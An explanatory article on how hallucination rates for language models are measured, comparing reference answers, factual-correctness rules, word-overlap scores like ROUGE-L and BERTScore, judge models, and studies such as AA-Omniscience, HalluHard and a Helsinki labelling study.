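# Measuring hallucination in language models: reference answers, knowledge-driven checking and expert validation

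## What does a hallucination score compare an answer with?

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting, a small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. It may cite a court case that doesn't exist, or date a book ten years too late, in the same fluent tone it uses for correct statements. Researchers call such errors hallucinations. Developers and independent testers publish hallucination rates for new models, usually as a single percentage.

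Evaluators calculate a hallucination rate by comparing a model's output with a chosen standard and counting the mismatches. A hallucination, in this sense, is a statement that is false or unsupported according to that standard, so readers need to know the standard to interpret the rate.

The easiest standard to apply is a reference answer, which is a short correct answer stored by the makers of a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule). An evaluator can instead give the model a document and check whether everything in the output follows from it. The company Vectara has run a public leaderboard of this kind since 2023. According to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, the enhanced version covers summaries, question answering and text written from data, all tasks where the model is given its source. The evaluator can also check whether the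 output is true, which is probably what most readers assume a hallucination rate measures. In practice, this means choosing a reference world, a set of documents or records whose contents count as fact, because nobody can compare a sentence with the world directly.

Checking an answer against a reference answer, a supplied document or the facts of the world often gives the same verdict. A small example shows how the verdicts can differ.

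### One question, four answers

Take the question "Who wrote *Frankenstein*?" and suppose that a benchmark stores the reference answer "Mary Shelley". Four models reply:

- (a) "Mary Shelley"
- (b) "Mary Shelley, who published it anonymously in 1818"
- (c) "Mary Shelley, who published it anonymously in 1828"
- (d) "Percy Shelley"

The novel appeared anonymously in 1818, so (b) adds a true detail and (c) adds a date that is ten years off. Percy Shelley, the author's husband, wrote the preface to the first edition but not the novel.

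A claim is one checkable statement taken from a longer output. Answer (b) makes three claims: Mary Shelley wrote the book, it came out anonymously, and it came out in 1818. Answer (c) repeats the first two but gives the wrong year. An evaluator who scores whole answers has to give (c) a single mark, while one who scores claims finds two right and one wrong.

An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while an extrinsic hallucination is a claim that cannot be checked against the source. If the source is the stored answer, (d) is an intrinsic hallucination. The years in (b) and (c) are both extrinsic, because the stored answer, "Mary Shelley", does not give a publication date. The true year and the false year therefore get the same label, and checking against the stored answer cannot distinguish them.

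In *HalluHard*, a benchmark of long answers with citations, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) sort hallucinations by whether the missing support should have come from the documents in the conversation or from what the model learned in training. They concede that the second kind is hard to test, because an answer that conflicts with a Wikipedia article may still agree with another page the model learned from.

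Suppose instead that the model must answer from an 1818 review that credits the novel, which was published anonymously, to Percy Shelley. The source now fully supports answer (d), and answer (a) becomes an intrinsic hallucination, although it is true and matches the stored answer word for word. This scoring is reasonable for testing whether a model sticks to the text it is given, as a firm summarising its own contracts would want, but it can't show whether the model knows who wrote *Frankenstein*. Fan and colleagues also object that tests against a supplied text mix hallucination with failure to follow instructions, because a model can fail them by ignoring the instruction to use only that text.

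Even with the reference answer restored, an evaluator could judge an answer by two different criteria. Reference faithfulness requires the reference to support everything in the answer. Factual correctness requires that nothing in the answer be contradicted or false, whether or not the reference mentions it. An evaluator could also use a looser check and consider only whether the answer agrees with the reference on the point in question, here the author.

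| Answer | Reference faithfulness | Factual correctness | Agreement on the author only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (a) Mary Shelley | sound | sound | sound |
| (b) Mary Shelley, anonymously, 1818 | hallucination | sound | sound |
| (c) Mary Shelley, anonymously, 1828 | hallucination | hallucination | sound |
| (d) Percy Shelley | hallucination | hallucination | hallucination |

The same four answers produce a hallucination rate of 75%, 50% or 25%, depending on the column. If the aim is to find false statements, 50% is right, and each of the other figures reflects one error. Reference faithfulness gives a false positive on answer (b), where it flags a sound statement as a hallucination. The author-only check gives a false negative on answer (c), where it misses a hallucination. However, an evaluator who wanted answers to contain nothing beyond the reference would count (b) as a failure.

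### Agreement beyond chance

To find out how often an automatic check makes such errors, researchers compare its labels with those of people, ideally experts. They then need to measure how well two labellers agree, either two experts or an expert and a judge model (a language model that labels or scores another model's output). The percentage of matching labels is a poor guide when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two people each label 100 answers, and each calls 90 of them sound and 10 hallucinated. If both had assigned their labels at random in those proportions, we would still expect them to agree on 82 answers, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

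Cohen's kappa subtracts this expected agreement:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the two labellers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. With two labels, if the first labeller flags a share *a* of the items and the second a share *b*, then pₑ = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means as much agreement as expected by chance, and a negative value means less.

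If the two people above agree on 90 of their 100 answers, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. If each had flagged half the answers, chance agreement would have been 0.50, and the same 90 matches would give a kappa of 0.80. In the first case, each person flagged ten answers but only five were the same, so they agree much less on what a hallucination is than "90% agreement" suggests.

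### AA-Omniscience and its denominator

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, illustrates the choice of standard and of what to count. It is a reference-based evaluation, which means it scores an output by comparing it with a reference answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and the sciences. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or removed those that were ambiguous or too easy. Each question calls for a short, exact answer such as a name, a date or a number. The model gets no search tool or documents, and is told to answer only if it is confident, since declining is better than being wrong.

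A judge model then gives each reply one of four grades. Jackson and colleagues chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge because it matched human grading better than the other models they tried. In their example, the question is about the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct because it is accurate but not detailed enough, and "28.0" is incorrect. A reply that the model is not certain counts as not attempted.

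They describe a correct answer as one that "fully contains or is equivalent to the reference answer". Taken literally, this would count the *Frankenstein* answer with the wrong year as correct, because it contains "Mary Shelley". The benchmark asks for short answers, which leave little room for false additions, so the gap probably does little harm here. It would matter much more in a test where models write paragraphs.

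The hallucination rate itself is

incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted).

The hallucination rate covers only the questions that the model failed to get right. It is the share of those on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of a partial one or none. A declined question adds to the denominator but not the numerator, so declining lowers the rate, and a model that declined everything would have a rate of 0%. Such a model would also do fairly well on the benchmark's headline score, which is the number of correct answers minus the number of incorrect ones, as a percentage of all questions. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that it would have scored 0 and come fourth among the 36 models they tested. The model that declined most often still attempted 42% of the questions.

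In October 2026 Artificial Analysis launched a revised version. It has 3,000 questions, and each model answers each question once, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower than they did on the old set. On the *AA-Omniscience v1.1* results page, two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium setting and Gemini 4 Argon at its high setting, have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its maximum setting, has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67.

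Those two figures give an approximate hallucination rate for Fable 5.2. If the model answers 79 questions in 100 correctly and its net score is 67, it answers about 12 incorrectly. Those 12 are roughly 57% of the 21 questions without a correct answer. So the model with the best overall score on the benchmark has a hallucination rate above one half, although it gives a wrong answer to only about one question in eight.

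A rate built this way is easy to misread. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reported the Google model's result as the share of factual questions on which it hallucinates, but the 4.2% applies only to questions the model did not get right. Voss also puts the model among those with at least 45% of answers correct. That leaves at most 55 questions in every 100, and 4.2% of 55 is a little over two, so the model hallucinated on at most that many. The misreading makes the model look worse than it is. For Fable 5.2, the same mistake would give 57 wrong answers in 100 instead of 12.

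A low rate doesn't require much knowledge either. LFM3-1.7B is third on Artificial Analysis' list, at 8%, though its name indicates only 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is tiny by current standards. By the formula, it declined or partly answered about 92% of the questions it failed to get right. Knowing when to decline is useful, particularly for a model that can pass a hard question on to a search tool, but it is a different ability from knowing the answer. Artificial Analysis includes accuracy and the hallucination rate as separate components in its composite index of model ability, with twice the weight on accuracy.

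The rate can also change a lot between one model and its successor. On the older question set, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a fall from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points. This means Sol declined or gave a partial answer on 8% of the questions it did not get right, compared with 49% for Astra.

### The same models on another test

Two models from late 2025 have hallucination rates on both AA-Omniscience and HalluHard. HalluHard tests models in three-turn conversations on law, research, medicine and coding. Outside coding, it counts a claim as a hallucination if the source the model cites does not exist or does not support the claim.

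| | AA-Omniscience at launch | HalluHard, no web search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compared with | a reference answer | the cited source (for code, whether packages and functions exist) |
| Denominator | questions not answered correctly | claims checked (for code, whole responses) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 79.5% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 81% | 64.8% |

Anthropic's small Haiku model looks three times as trustworthy as GPT-5 on AA-Omniscience but less trustworthy than GPT-5 on HalluHard. Jackson and colleagues ran GPT-5 at high reasoning effort and Fan and colleagues used the default, but this difference seems unlikely to explain such a large reversal.

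The treatment of declined answers is a better candidate. Haiku got only 16% of the AA-Omniscience questions right, against 39% for GPT-5, but it had a low hallucination rate because it usually declined when it did not know. Converted to all questions, the published figures come to about 22 wrong answers in 100 for Haiku and 49 for GPT-5, so Haiku did give fewer wrong answers, though the gap is smaller than the hallucination rates suggest. A request for a long answer with citations gives a cautious model much less opportunity to decline. Fan and colleagues found that models abstained far more often on short factual questions than in long open-ended writing. If that is the explanation, Haiku's AA-Omniscience result reflects its tendency to decline, which it has little chance to do on HalluHard.

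Easier material changes the rate even more. Fan and colleagues note that, even without web access, GPT-5 models can have a hallucination rate of around 1% on LongFact, an older test of long factual answers on topics well documented on the web. Published hallucination rates for this one family of models therefore include about 1%, 65% and 81%.

Readers may not be able to tell which kind of figure a developer has reported. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it noted in its announcement that the evaluation scores were the maximum at any effort setting. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that the model's system card, the technical document meant to explain how OpenAI ran its tests, does not always do so properly.

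## Why do word-overlap and similarity scores misjudge answers?

A person can quickly compare four answers about *Frankenstein* with a reference, but few evaluators can do this for thousands of answers. Many instead use a formula that measures how similar two texts are, and treat low-scoring answers as hallucinations. Two common choices are ROUGE-L and BERTScore, which computer scientists designed to grade automatic summaries, translations and image captions rather than to detect hallucinations.

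### ROUGE-L step by step

Chin-Yew Lin introduced the ROUGE scores in 2004 to compare a program's summary of a text with one written by a person. The L in ROUGE-L stands for "longest common subsequence", the longest series of words that both summaries contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. "Mary Shelley" shares a series of two words with "Mary Wollstonecraft Shelley" but only one with "Shelley, Mary", because the order differs.

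If that series has L words, the answer has n words and the reference has m words, then

precision = L / n

recall = L / m

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2L / (n + m)

Precision is the share of the answer that matches the reference, and recall is the share of the reference that turns up in the answer. F1 combines the two, so that a low value for either one pulls the score down. Here are the four *Frankenstein* answers, scored against "Mary Shelley":

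| Answer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (a) Mary Shelley | 2/2 | 2/2 | 1.00 |
| (b) Mary Shelley, who published it anonymously in 1818 | 2/8 | 2/2 | 0.40 |
| (c) Mary Shelley, who published it anonymously in 1828 | 2/8 | 2/2 | 0.40 |
| (d) Percy Shelley | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 |

The answer with the wrong author scores higher than the one with the right author and a true date. To turn scores into labels, an evaluator chooses a cut-off and counts every answer below it as a hallucination. With a cut-off of 0.5, answer (b) fails although everything in it is true, and (d) passes. Answer (c) also fails, but because of its length. It would get the same score with any other year.

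This cut-off gives a hallucination rate of 50%, the same as judging by factual correctness, but two of the four labels are wrong. The rates match because the false positive on (b) and the false negative on (d) cancel out.

Small changes to the rule can change the rate a lot. If an answer must score above 0.5 rather than at least 0.5, (d) fails too, and the rate is 75%. With a cut-off of 0.3, all four answers pass and the rate is 0%. Published studies also use different cut-offs. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) lists papers with cut-offs of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 for various similarity scores, and two that tried a range from 0.1 to 1.0. No cut-off on F1 labels all four *Frankenstein* answers correctly, because any value low enough to accept (b) also accepts (c) and (d).

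The F1 score also depends heavily on length. When an answer contains the whole reference, L equals m, and F1 becomes 2m / (n + m). Such an answer passes a cut-off of 0.5 only if it is at most three times as long as the reference. At 0.3, the limit is a little under six times. One real answer about the date of *Pride and Prejudice* was a twelve-word sentence that named Jane Austen and ended with the correct year, 1813. The reference was "1813", so the answer scored 2/13, or about 0.15, and failed at both cut-offs.

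Penalizing length makes sense for summaries, because the reference is itself a summary of about the right length and padding is a fault. Researchers also tend to compare systems by averaging scores over many summaries, so some of the errors on individual texts cancel out. But a hallucination label has to be right for each individual answer.

### BERTScore and similar meanings

ROUGE-L also fails when a correct answer uses different words from the reference. For a question about what a topographic map shows, the answer "Elevation" scores 0 against the reference "Relief". *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) aims to solve this problem. It gives the example of "people like foreign cars", which two older overlap scores rate as closer to "people like visiting places abroad" than to "consumers prefer imported cars".

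BERTScore runs the reference and the answer through BERT, an early language model, or one of its relatives. The model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in that sentence. BERTScore then pairs each token in the reference with the most similar token in the answer, and averages these similarities to get recall. It does the same in the other direction to get precision, and combines the two into an F1 score. An evaluator can also give rare words more weight.

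Raw scores fall in a narrow range, which makes them hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues therefore rescale them so that the average score for two random sentences is 0.

Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on the output of 363 translation and image-captioning systems and found that it followed human ratings more closely than existing scores did. But a better measure of similarity doesn't help much in judging whether an answer is correct. A reference translation covers everything the output should say, while the reference "Mary Shelley" covers only one fact. It contains no date to compare with 1818 or 1828, so BERTScore has no basis for preferring (b) to (c). "Percy Shelley" is wrong but probably quite close to the reference, because it names another writer with the same surname.

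### How bad labels distort tests of detectors

These errors matter a lot in research on hallucination detectors, which are programs that try to spot wrong answers without a reference, often from signs that the model was unsure. To test a detector, researchers have a model answer benchmark questions, label the answers with a score such as ROUGE-L, and check whether the detector rates the answers labeled wrong as more suspicious. They usually report the AUROC, which is the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Perfect ranking gives 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

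In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak and colleagues (2025) repeated such tests with two sets of labels. Two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, answered more than 11,000 questions from NQ-Open (real Google searches), TriviaQA (trivia) and SQuAD (longer and more complex questions). One set of labels came from ROUGE-L with a cut-off of 0.3. The other came from a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, which compared each answer with the reference and counted refusals as hallucinations.

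To check the labels, three volunteers each read 200 of Mistral's answers. They agreed well with one another, with a kappa of 0.80. The published results fit the following counts:

- The volunteers found 70 hallucinations.
- The judge flagged 91 answers, including 67 of those 70.
- The ROUGE-L rule flagged 167 answers and also caught 67, so it marked 100 sound answers as hallucinations.

Agreement with the volunteers' labels (kappa) was 0.72 for the judge and 0.14 for ROUGE-L. One passage in the paper describes the opposite pattern, in which ROUGE-L misses many hallucinations, but the results table and the abstract contradict it.

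The sample exaggerates the gap because Janiak and colleagues deliberately picked answers on which ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed. The two methods must have agreed on some answers, since both must have flagged at least 64 of the same 70 hallucinations, but 0.14 is still not an estimate for ordinary answers. The volunteers were friends and acquaintances of the researchers, not subject experts, though that is probably a minor weakness for questions of this kind.

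They then scored six detectors against both sets of labels. Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words. Length-normalised entropy measures a similar quantity over ten sampled answers and corrects for their length, while semantic entropy measures how much the ten answers differ in meaning. EigenScore, eRank and LogDet are calculated from patterns in the model's internal activity. The table gives the average AUROC over the three datasets when the models received no example answers. The last row uses only the length of the answer instead of a detector.

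| | Llama, ROUGE-L labels | Llama, judge labels | Mistral, ROUGE-L labels | Mistral, judge labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| LogDet | 0.545 | 0.520 | 0.678 | 0.544 |
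| Answer length | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |

All six detectors did worse on Mistral's answers when scored against the judge's labels. On Llama's answers, three did worse and three did slightly or clearly better, so "illusion" is too strong for those results. But the detectors' ranking on Llama's answers also changed, as eRank fell from first to fourth and semantic entropy took first place.

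Janiak and colleagues' abstract gives the largest fall as 45.9%, for perplexity on Mistral's NQ-Open answers. AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584, and they divided the difference by the lower score. Dividing by the original score gives a fall of 31%. Neither percentage is ideal, because guessing scores 0.5 on this scale. Perplexity lost about three quarters of its apparent advantage over guessing.

### Answer length

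Answer length predicted the ROUGE-L labels better than all six detectors did, on both models. The formula gives a long answer a low F1 when the reference is short, whether the answer is right or wrong, so anything that measures length will predict the label. Janiak and colleagues found that answers of more than 100 tokens always fell below the 0.3 cut-off. A 100-word answer would need a reference of at least 18 words to pass.

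Some detectors largely measure length too. EigenScore's correlation with answer length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. Repeating sentences in Mistral's NQ-Open answers added no new facts but raised the AUROC under ROUGE-L from 0.852 to 0.964.

Santilli and colleagues explained why this is worse than ordinary error. If the labels contain mistakes unrelated to a detector's scores, the AUROC moves towards 0.5, but the mistakes don't favour any one detector. If the mistakes and the scores share a cause, such as length, some detectors look better or worse than they are, and more data will not fix it. For example, sequence probability, a simple detector, multiplies the probabilities the model gave each token. With a probability of 0.9 per token, an answer of 10 tokens scores 0.35 and an answer of 40 tokens scores about 0.015. The longer answer looks far less certain, although every token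 had the same probability. ROUGE-L tends to mark that longer answer as wrong, so the detector's low score counts as a correct prediction.

The same pattern appeared in tests with eight detection methods, four models and four datasets. Answer length was a competitive detector when the labels came from word overlap or from scores like BERTScore, but it ranked last when the labels came from judge models. An evaluator could therefore favour a particular method by choosing how answers are labelled. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) includes an experiment in which the labelling rule is chosen to improve the ranking of one detection method at a time.

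However, wrong answers did tend to be longer according to the judge's labels, so length is not purely an artefact. In a second round, Janiak and colleagues put five example answers in the prompt. The average length of ten sampled answers then had an AUROC of 0.713 for Mistral, higher than every detector except semantic entropy. For Llama, four of the six detectors beat it. A new detector should at least do better than answer length.

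### Do the scores agree with people, or with each other?

Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, looked at a wider range of methods. Their six sets of metrics were:

- word overlap, including ROUGE-L
- BERTScore and a variant, Knowledge-BERTScore, that compares the output with a supplied source text instead of a reference answer
- UniEval, a model trained to rate consistency
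- Q², which generates questions from the output and checks whether the source gives the same answers
- two classifiers, a small trained one called Critic and a judge model that they label GPT-4, though it was the cheaper GPT-4o-mini
- an ensemble that combines several of these

They applied the metrics to four datasets of questions and conversations and to 37 models, with between 125 million and 70 billion parameters.

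Two of the datasets, Begin and HaluEval, already had hallucination labels, which allowed a comparison with human judgement. HaluEval is a weaker test of this because ChatGPT generated its hallucinated answers. The judge model did best, averaging 0.74 on a measure where guessing gets 0.50 to 0.56. Knowledge-BERTScore averaged 0.65 on a slightly different measure, where guessing gets 0.50, but ranged from 0.43 on one set of conversations to 0.83 on HaluEval's questions. UniEval's consistency score averaged 0.50, no better than guessing. The comparison left out ROUGE-L and ordinary BERTScore, so it is only indirect evidence against them.

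Some of the better results are also misleading. Kulkarni and colleagues chose the cut-off for each metric that best matched the labels. On one part of Begin, the best cut-off for Knowledge-BERTScore flagged 3,804 of 3,805 responses. Because about 82% of those responses were hallucinations, flagging nearly everything gave a weighted F1 of 0.74, calculated on labels rather than words, which was higher than the judge model's 0.71. The problem would have shown up in Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for a rule that flags everything.

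Correlations between the metrics were also mostly weak, and UniEval's consistency score had a moderate negative correlation with the judge model on Begin. Google's Gemma models got low Knowledge-BERTScores but good marks from the judge because they often declined to answer. A reply that declines has little in common with any source text, so it gets a low similarity score, much as a wrong answer would.

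### Can shorter answers or better cut-offs rescue overlap scores?

ROUGE-L still has practical advantages. It needs very little computing power, always gives the same score for the same texts, and anyone can check a score by hand. A judge model needs far more computing power, and its labels may change when the provider updates it.

ROUGE-L also did better than BERTScore in the tests by Janiak and colleagues. They measured how well each score separated the answers that the judge called right from those it called wrong, across all cut-offs. With no examples in the prompt, ROUGE-L had an AUROC of 0.88 for Llama and 0.83 for Mistral, against 0.77 and 0.73 for BERTScore. This suggests that ROUGE-L ranked the answers reasonably well, and that the fixed cut-off of 0.3 caused many of its errors.

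Word overlap may be enough when the answer must be a single name or a number in a fixed format, but it is less reliable when answers can be nearly right. In the AA-Omniscience example about coal coke, "25" was partially correct and "28.0" was wrong, but both score 0 against the reference "24.8". Overlap can also give credit to a wrong answer. One model said that a season of *Grey's Anatomy* had "23 episodes" when the reference was "24 episodes", and the shared word "episodes" gives it a score of 0.5.

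Asking for short answers doesn't reliably solve this problem. Janiak and colleagues' prompts told the models to answer as briefly as possible, but they often didn't. On NQ-Open, the ROUGE-L rule counted 7.8% of Mistral's answers as correct, while the judge counted 39.0%. Giving the models five examples of very short answers narrowed the gap to 20.9% against 35.8% for Mistral and nearly closed it for Llama, at 28.1% against 29.2%.

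But the examples seem to have changed more than the format. Llama refused 139 of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions without them and 692 with them, and its accuracy according to the judge fell from 43.2% to 29.2%. The answers were easier to score, but the model was behaving differently. Larger and newer models probably follow such instructions better, which would make this remedy more useful now than it was for Llama 3.1 8B. It still doesn't work for testing the long answers that people often want.

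The other remedy is to tune the cut-off. Santilli and colleagues found that the best value changes with the task and with how wordy the model is, so a cut-off that works for one model may fail for another. Tuning also replaces one kind of error with another. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) fitted ROUGE-L cut-offs to human labels. The best values were only 0.03 to 0.07, most of the remaining errors were missed hallucinations, and kappa still reached no more than 0.48. At a cut-off of 0.03, an answer that shares a single word with the reference passes if the two total no more than 66 words.

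Santilli and colleagues had more success using only the recall part of ROUGE-L, without precision. They set the cut-off at 1, so an answer passes only if it contains every word of the reference in the same order. On 450 answers labelled by humans, this method matched the human labels more closely than the other overlap and similarity scores did, but less closely than judge models did.

It also removes the penalty on length. On the *Frankenstein* answers, it gives the same labels as checking only the author, so it misses the false date in (c). Santilli and colleagues warn that a model could exploit the rule by giving several answers at once. For example, "Either Percy Shelley or Mary Shelley" would pass.

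## Why are true additions counted as hallucinations?

Overlap and similarity scores compare texts without checking facts. Even a labeller that understands language will flag true additions if it is told to flag anything the reference does not support. Suppose a literature professor gets the four *Frankenstein* answers and this instruction, with "Mary Shelley" as the reference. The professor knows that the extra details in answer (b) are true, but still has to flag the answer because the reference doesn't mention those details.

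Valjakka and colleagues, at the University of Helsinki, think this causes many wrong labels in tests of hallucination detectors. The labels are supposed to show whether an answer is factually correct, but common labelling methods check whether the reference supports it. The group wrote both criteria as rules and measured how much the choice matters.

### The two rules

Let *a* be an answer, *c* a claim in it, and *R* the reference, which may include several acceptable answers. Then

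- R ⊨ c means that the reference gives enough evidence for the claim
- R ⊭ c means that it does not
- R ⊨ ¬c means that the reference contradicts the claim.

Each rule gives 1 for a hallucination and 0 for a sound answer:

y_faith(a, R) = 1 if, for at least one claim c in a, R ⊭ c

y_fact(a, R) = 1 if, for at least one claim c in a, R ⊨ ¬c, or c is verifiable and false

The faithfulness rule, y_faith, expresses reference faithfulness, and the correctness rule, y_fact, expresses factual correctness. A claim is verifiable if it gives a specific detail, such as a name, date or number. A vague reply or "I am not sure" is not a hallucination under the correctness rule, although it may be no use to anyone. (The judge in Janiak and colleagues' tests counted refusals as hallucinations, so evaluators who both care about correctness can still disagree here.)

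| Answer | Unsupported claims | Contradicted or false claims | y_faith | y_fact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (a) Mary Shelley | none | none | 0 | 0 |
| (b) Mary Shelley, anonymously, 1818 | anonymous, 1818 | none | 1 | 0 |
| (c) Mary Shelley, anonymously, 1828 | anonymous, 1828 | 1828 | 1 | 1 |
| (d) Percy Shelley | Percy Shelley | Percy Shelley | 1 | 1 |

The rules differ only on (b), because the reference, "Mary Shelley", neither supports nor contradicts the year 1818. The faithfulness rule treats a detail missing from the reference the same as one that contradicts it. The correctness rule distinguishes the two, but someone then has to check the extra detail against another source.

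If everything in the reference is true, it cannot support a false claim, so a labeller that applied the faithfulness rule perfectly would catch every factual hallucination. Its only errors would be false positives, where it flagged a correct answer for adding true information that isn't in the reference. Long answers would be wrongly flagged most often, since they usually add more.

### The Helsinki study

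Valjakka and colleagues drew 300 questions in roughly equal numbers from three datasets: TriviaQA, HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite a common misconception). Three small open models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B) each answered every question, giving 900 answers.

One annotator labelled all 900 answers by the correctness rule. They compared each answer with the reference, then used Wikipedia or a web search for details the reference did not settle. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of the answers. The two agreed on 271 (kappa 0.808), with the lowest agreement on TruthfulQA (0.69). The first annotator, whose labels the rest of the study uses, judged 401 answers to be hallucinations and 499 to be sound.

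The group then tried an entailment model, which judges whether one text follows from another. They used a version of T5-11B, a language model with 11 billion parameters. It took the reference as the premise and the tested model's answer as the possible conclusion, and an answer counted as a hallucination if the estimated probability of entailment was below 0.5. This method applies the faithfulness rule almost literally.

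The entailment model missed only 6 of the 401 hallucinations but flagged 468 of the 499 sound answers as hallucinations. Kappa was between 0.03 and 0.05 for the three sets of answers, which means agreement was barely better than chance, and over 98% of the errors in each set were false positives.

True additions may not explain all of this. The premise seems to have been the reference without the question, and "Mary Shelley" on its own doesn't entail even "Mary Shelley wrote *Frankenstein*". Lowering the cut-off to 0.01, the best value in hindsight, raised kappa to between 0.22 and 0.40. But a lower cut-off makes the test more lenient towards every addition, true or false, and at 0.01 the model missed 120 hallucinations and still flagged 187 sound answers.

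### Changing the instruction

A judge model can follow either rule, depending on the prompt. Valjakka and colleagues gave seven judges a "support" prompt, which defined a hallucination as "any claim that is not supported by, or contradicted by, the reference answer" and forbade outside knowledge. They also gave the judges a "correctness" prompt, which distinguished claims missing from the reference from claims that contradict it, and allowed correct extra details. The table shows the total errors over the three sets of answers and the range of kappa across them.

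| Judge | Sound answers flagged, of 499 (support → correctness) | Hallucinations missed, of 401 (support → correctness) | Kappa, support prompt | Kappa, correctness prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 381 → 76 | 4 → 47 | 0.02–0.31 | 0.62–0.78 |
| GPT-5-mini | 255 → 58 | 15 → 66 | 0.19–0.53 | 0.63–0.77 |
| GPT-5-nano | 172 → 65 | 50 → 90 | 0.39–0.59 | 0.60–0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84 → 54 | 43 → 58 | 0.69–0.74 | 0.71–0.76 |
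| Gemma-2-9B | 181 → 51 | 61 → 136 | 0.38–0.57 | 0.50–0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 278 → 95 | 48 → 122 | 0.21–0.38 | 0.43–0.61 |
| Llama-3-8B | 216 → 26 | 108 → 260 | 0.23–0.37 | 0.22–0.47 |

GPT-5.4, one of the two strongest judges, did worst of the seven with the support prompt. It flagged 297 of Mistral's 300 answers, including 144 of the 147 sound ones. With the correctness prompt, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.7, the other strong judge, whose kappa was nearly the same with both prompts.

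It is a little unfair to call GPT-5.4's labels mistakes, because they follow a literal reading of the prompt, which was to flag unsupported claims and ignore background knowledge. Claude Opus 4.7 seems to have interpreted the same prompt more loosely, which happened to match the human labels better. The study doesn't establish why the two models differ. A judge's score under the support prompt partly reflects how literally it follows instructions, so a model that follows them more closely can appear to be a worse judge.

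Every judge missed more hallucinations with the correctness prompt. The prompt was still clearly worthwhile for GPT-5.4, whose total errors fell from 385 to 123. It was not worthwhile for Llama-3-8B, which missed 260 of the 401 hallucinations and agreed less with the human labels on two of the three sets of answers, including its own answers.

Llama-3-8B had applied the rule correctly in six simple test cases, including a correct answer with a true addition. A likely explanation is that it lacked the necessary knowledge. The correctness prompt requires a judge to recognise that 1828 is the wrong year, and a small model that gives a wrong date when answering a question will probably accept the same date when judging. A judge therefore needs enough knowledge to apply the right criterion, or access to a source that has the facts.

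### Was it the criterion or the wording?

The correctness prompt was also longer than the support prompt, with explicit rules and a series of yes-or-no questions for the judge to answer, so the improvement could have come from this extra guidance. To check, Valjakka and colleagues wrote a detailed version of the support prompt and a short version of the correctness prompt, and had GPT-5-mini label all 900 answers with each of the four prompts.

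| | Short prompt | Detailed prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Support criterion: kappa | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Support criterion: sound answers flagged | 266 | 317 |
| Correctness criterion: kappa | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Correctness criterion: sound answers flagged | 60 | 56 |

Changing the criterion from support to correctness raised kappa by 0.31 with short prompts and 0.43 with detailed ones. Adding detail to the prompt barely changed kappa under the correctness criterion and lowered it under the support criterion, presumably because the judge applied the unsuitable rule more thoroughly. The short correctness prompt needed only a definition and one more sentence: "Information absent from the reference is not a hallucination if it is true."

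The correctness prompts also dropped the ban on outside knowledge, so the comparison changes two things at once. But judging correctness requires dropping the ban, because a judge can't tell whether an added date is true without outside knowledge.

Another experiment changed the answers and kept the prompt the same. The group took 140 answers that both annotators had called sound and had GPT-5.6 Sol cut each one down to its core. The model could delete words but not add, change or reorder them. Human auditors rejected two because the core answer was lost. In the remaining 138, the average length fell from 48 words to 16.

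GPT-5-mini, using the short support prompt, flagged 73 of the 138 original answers (52.9%) but only 32 of the shortened ones (23.2%). After shortening, 45 answers were no longer flagged and four were newly flagged. One of the 45 was about the city on the River Yarra. The original answer named Melbourne, as the reference did, and added that Melbourne is the capital of Victoria.

Additions therefore caused at least half of these false positives. They may have caused more, because the auditors checked that the core was intact but not that every addition was gone.

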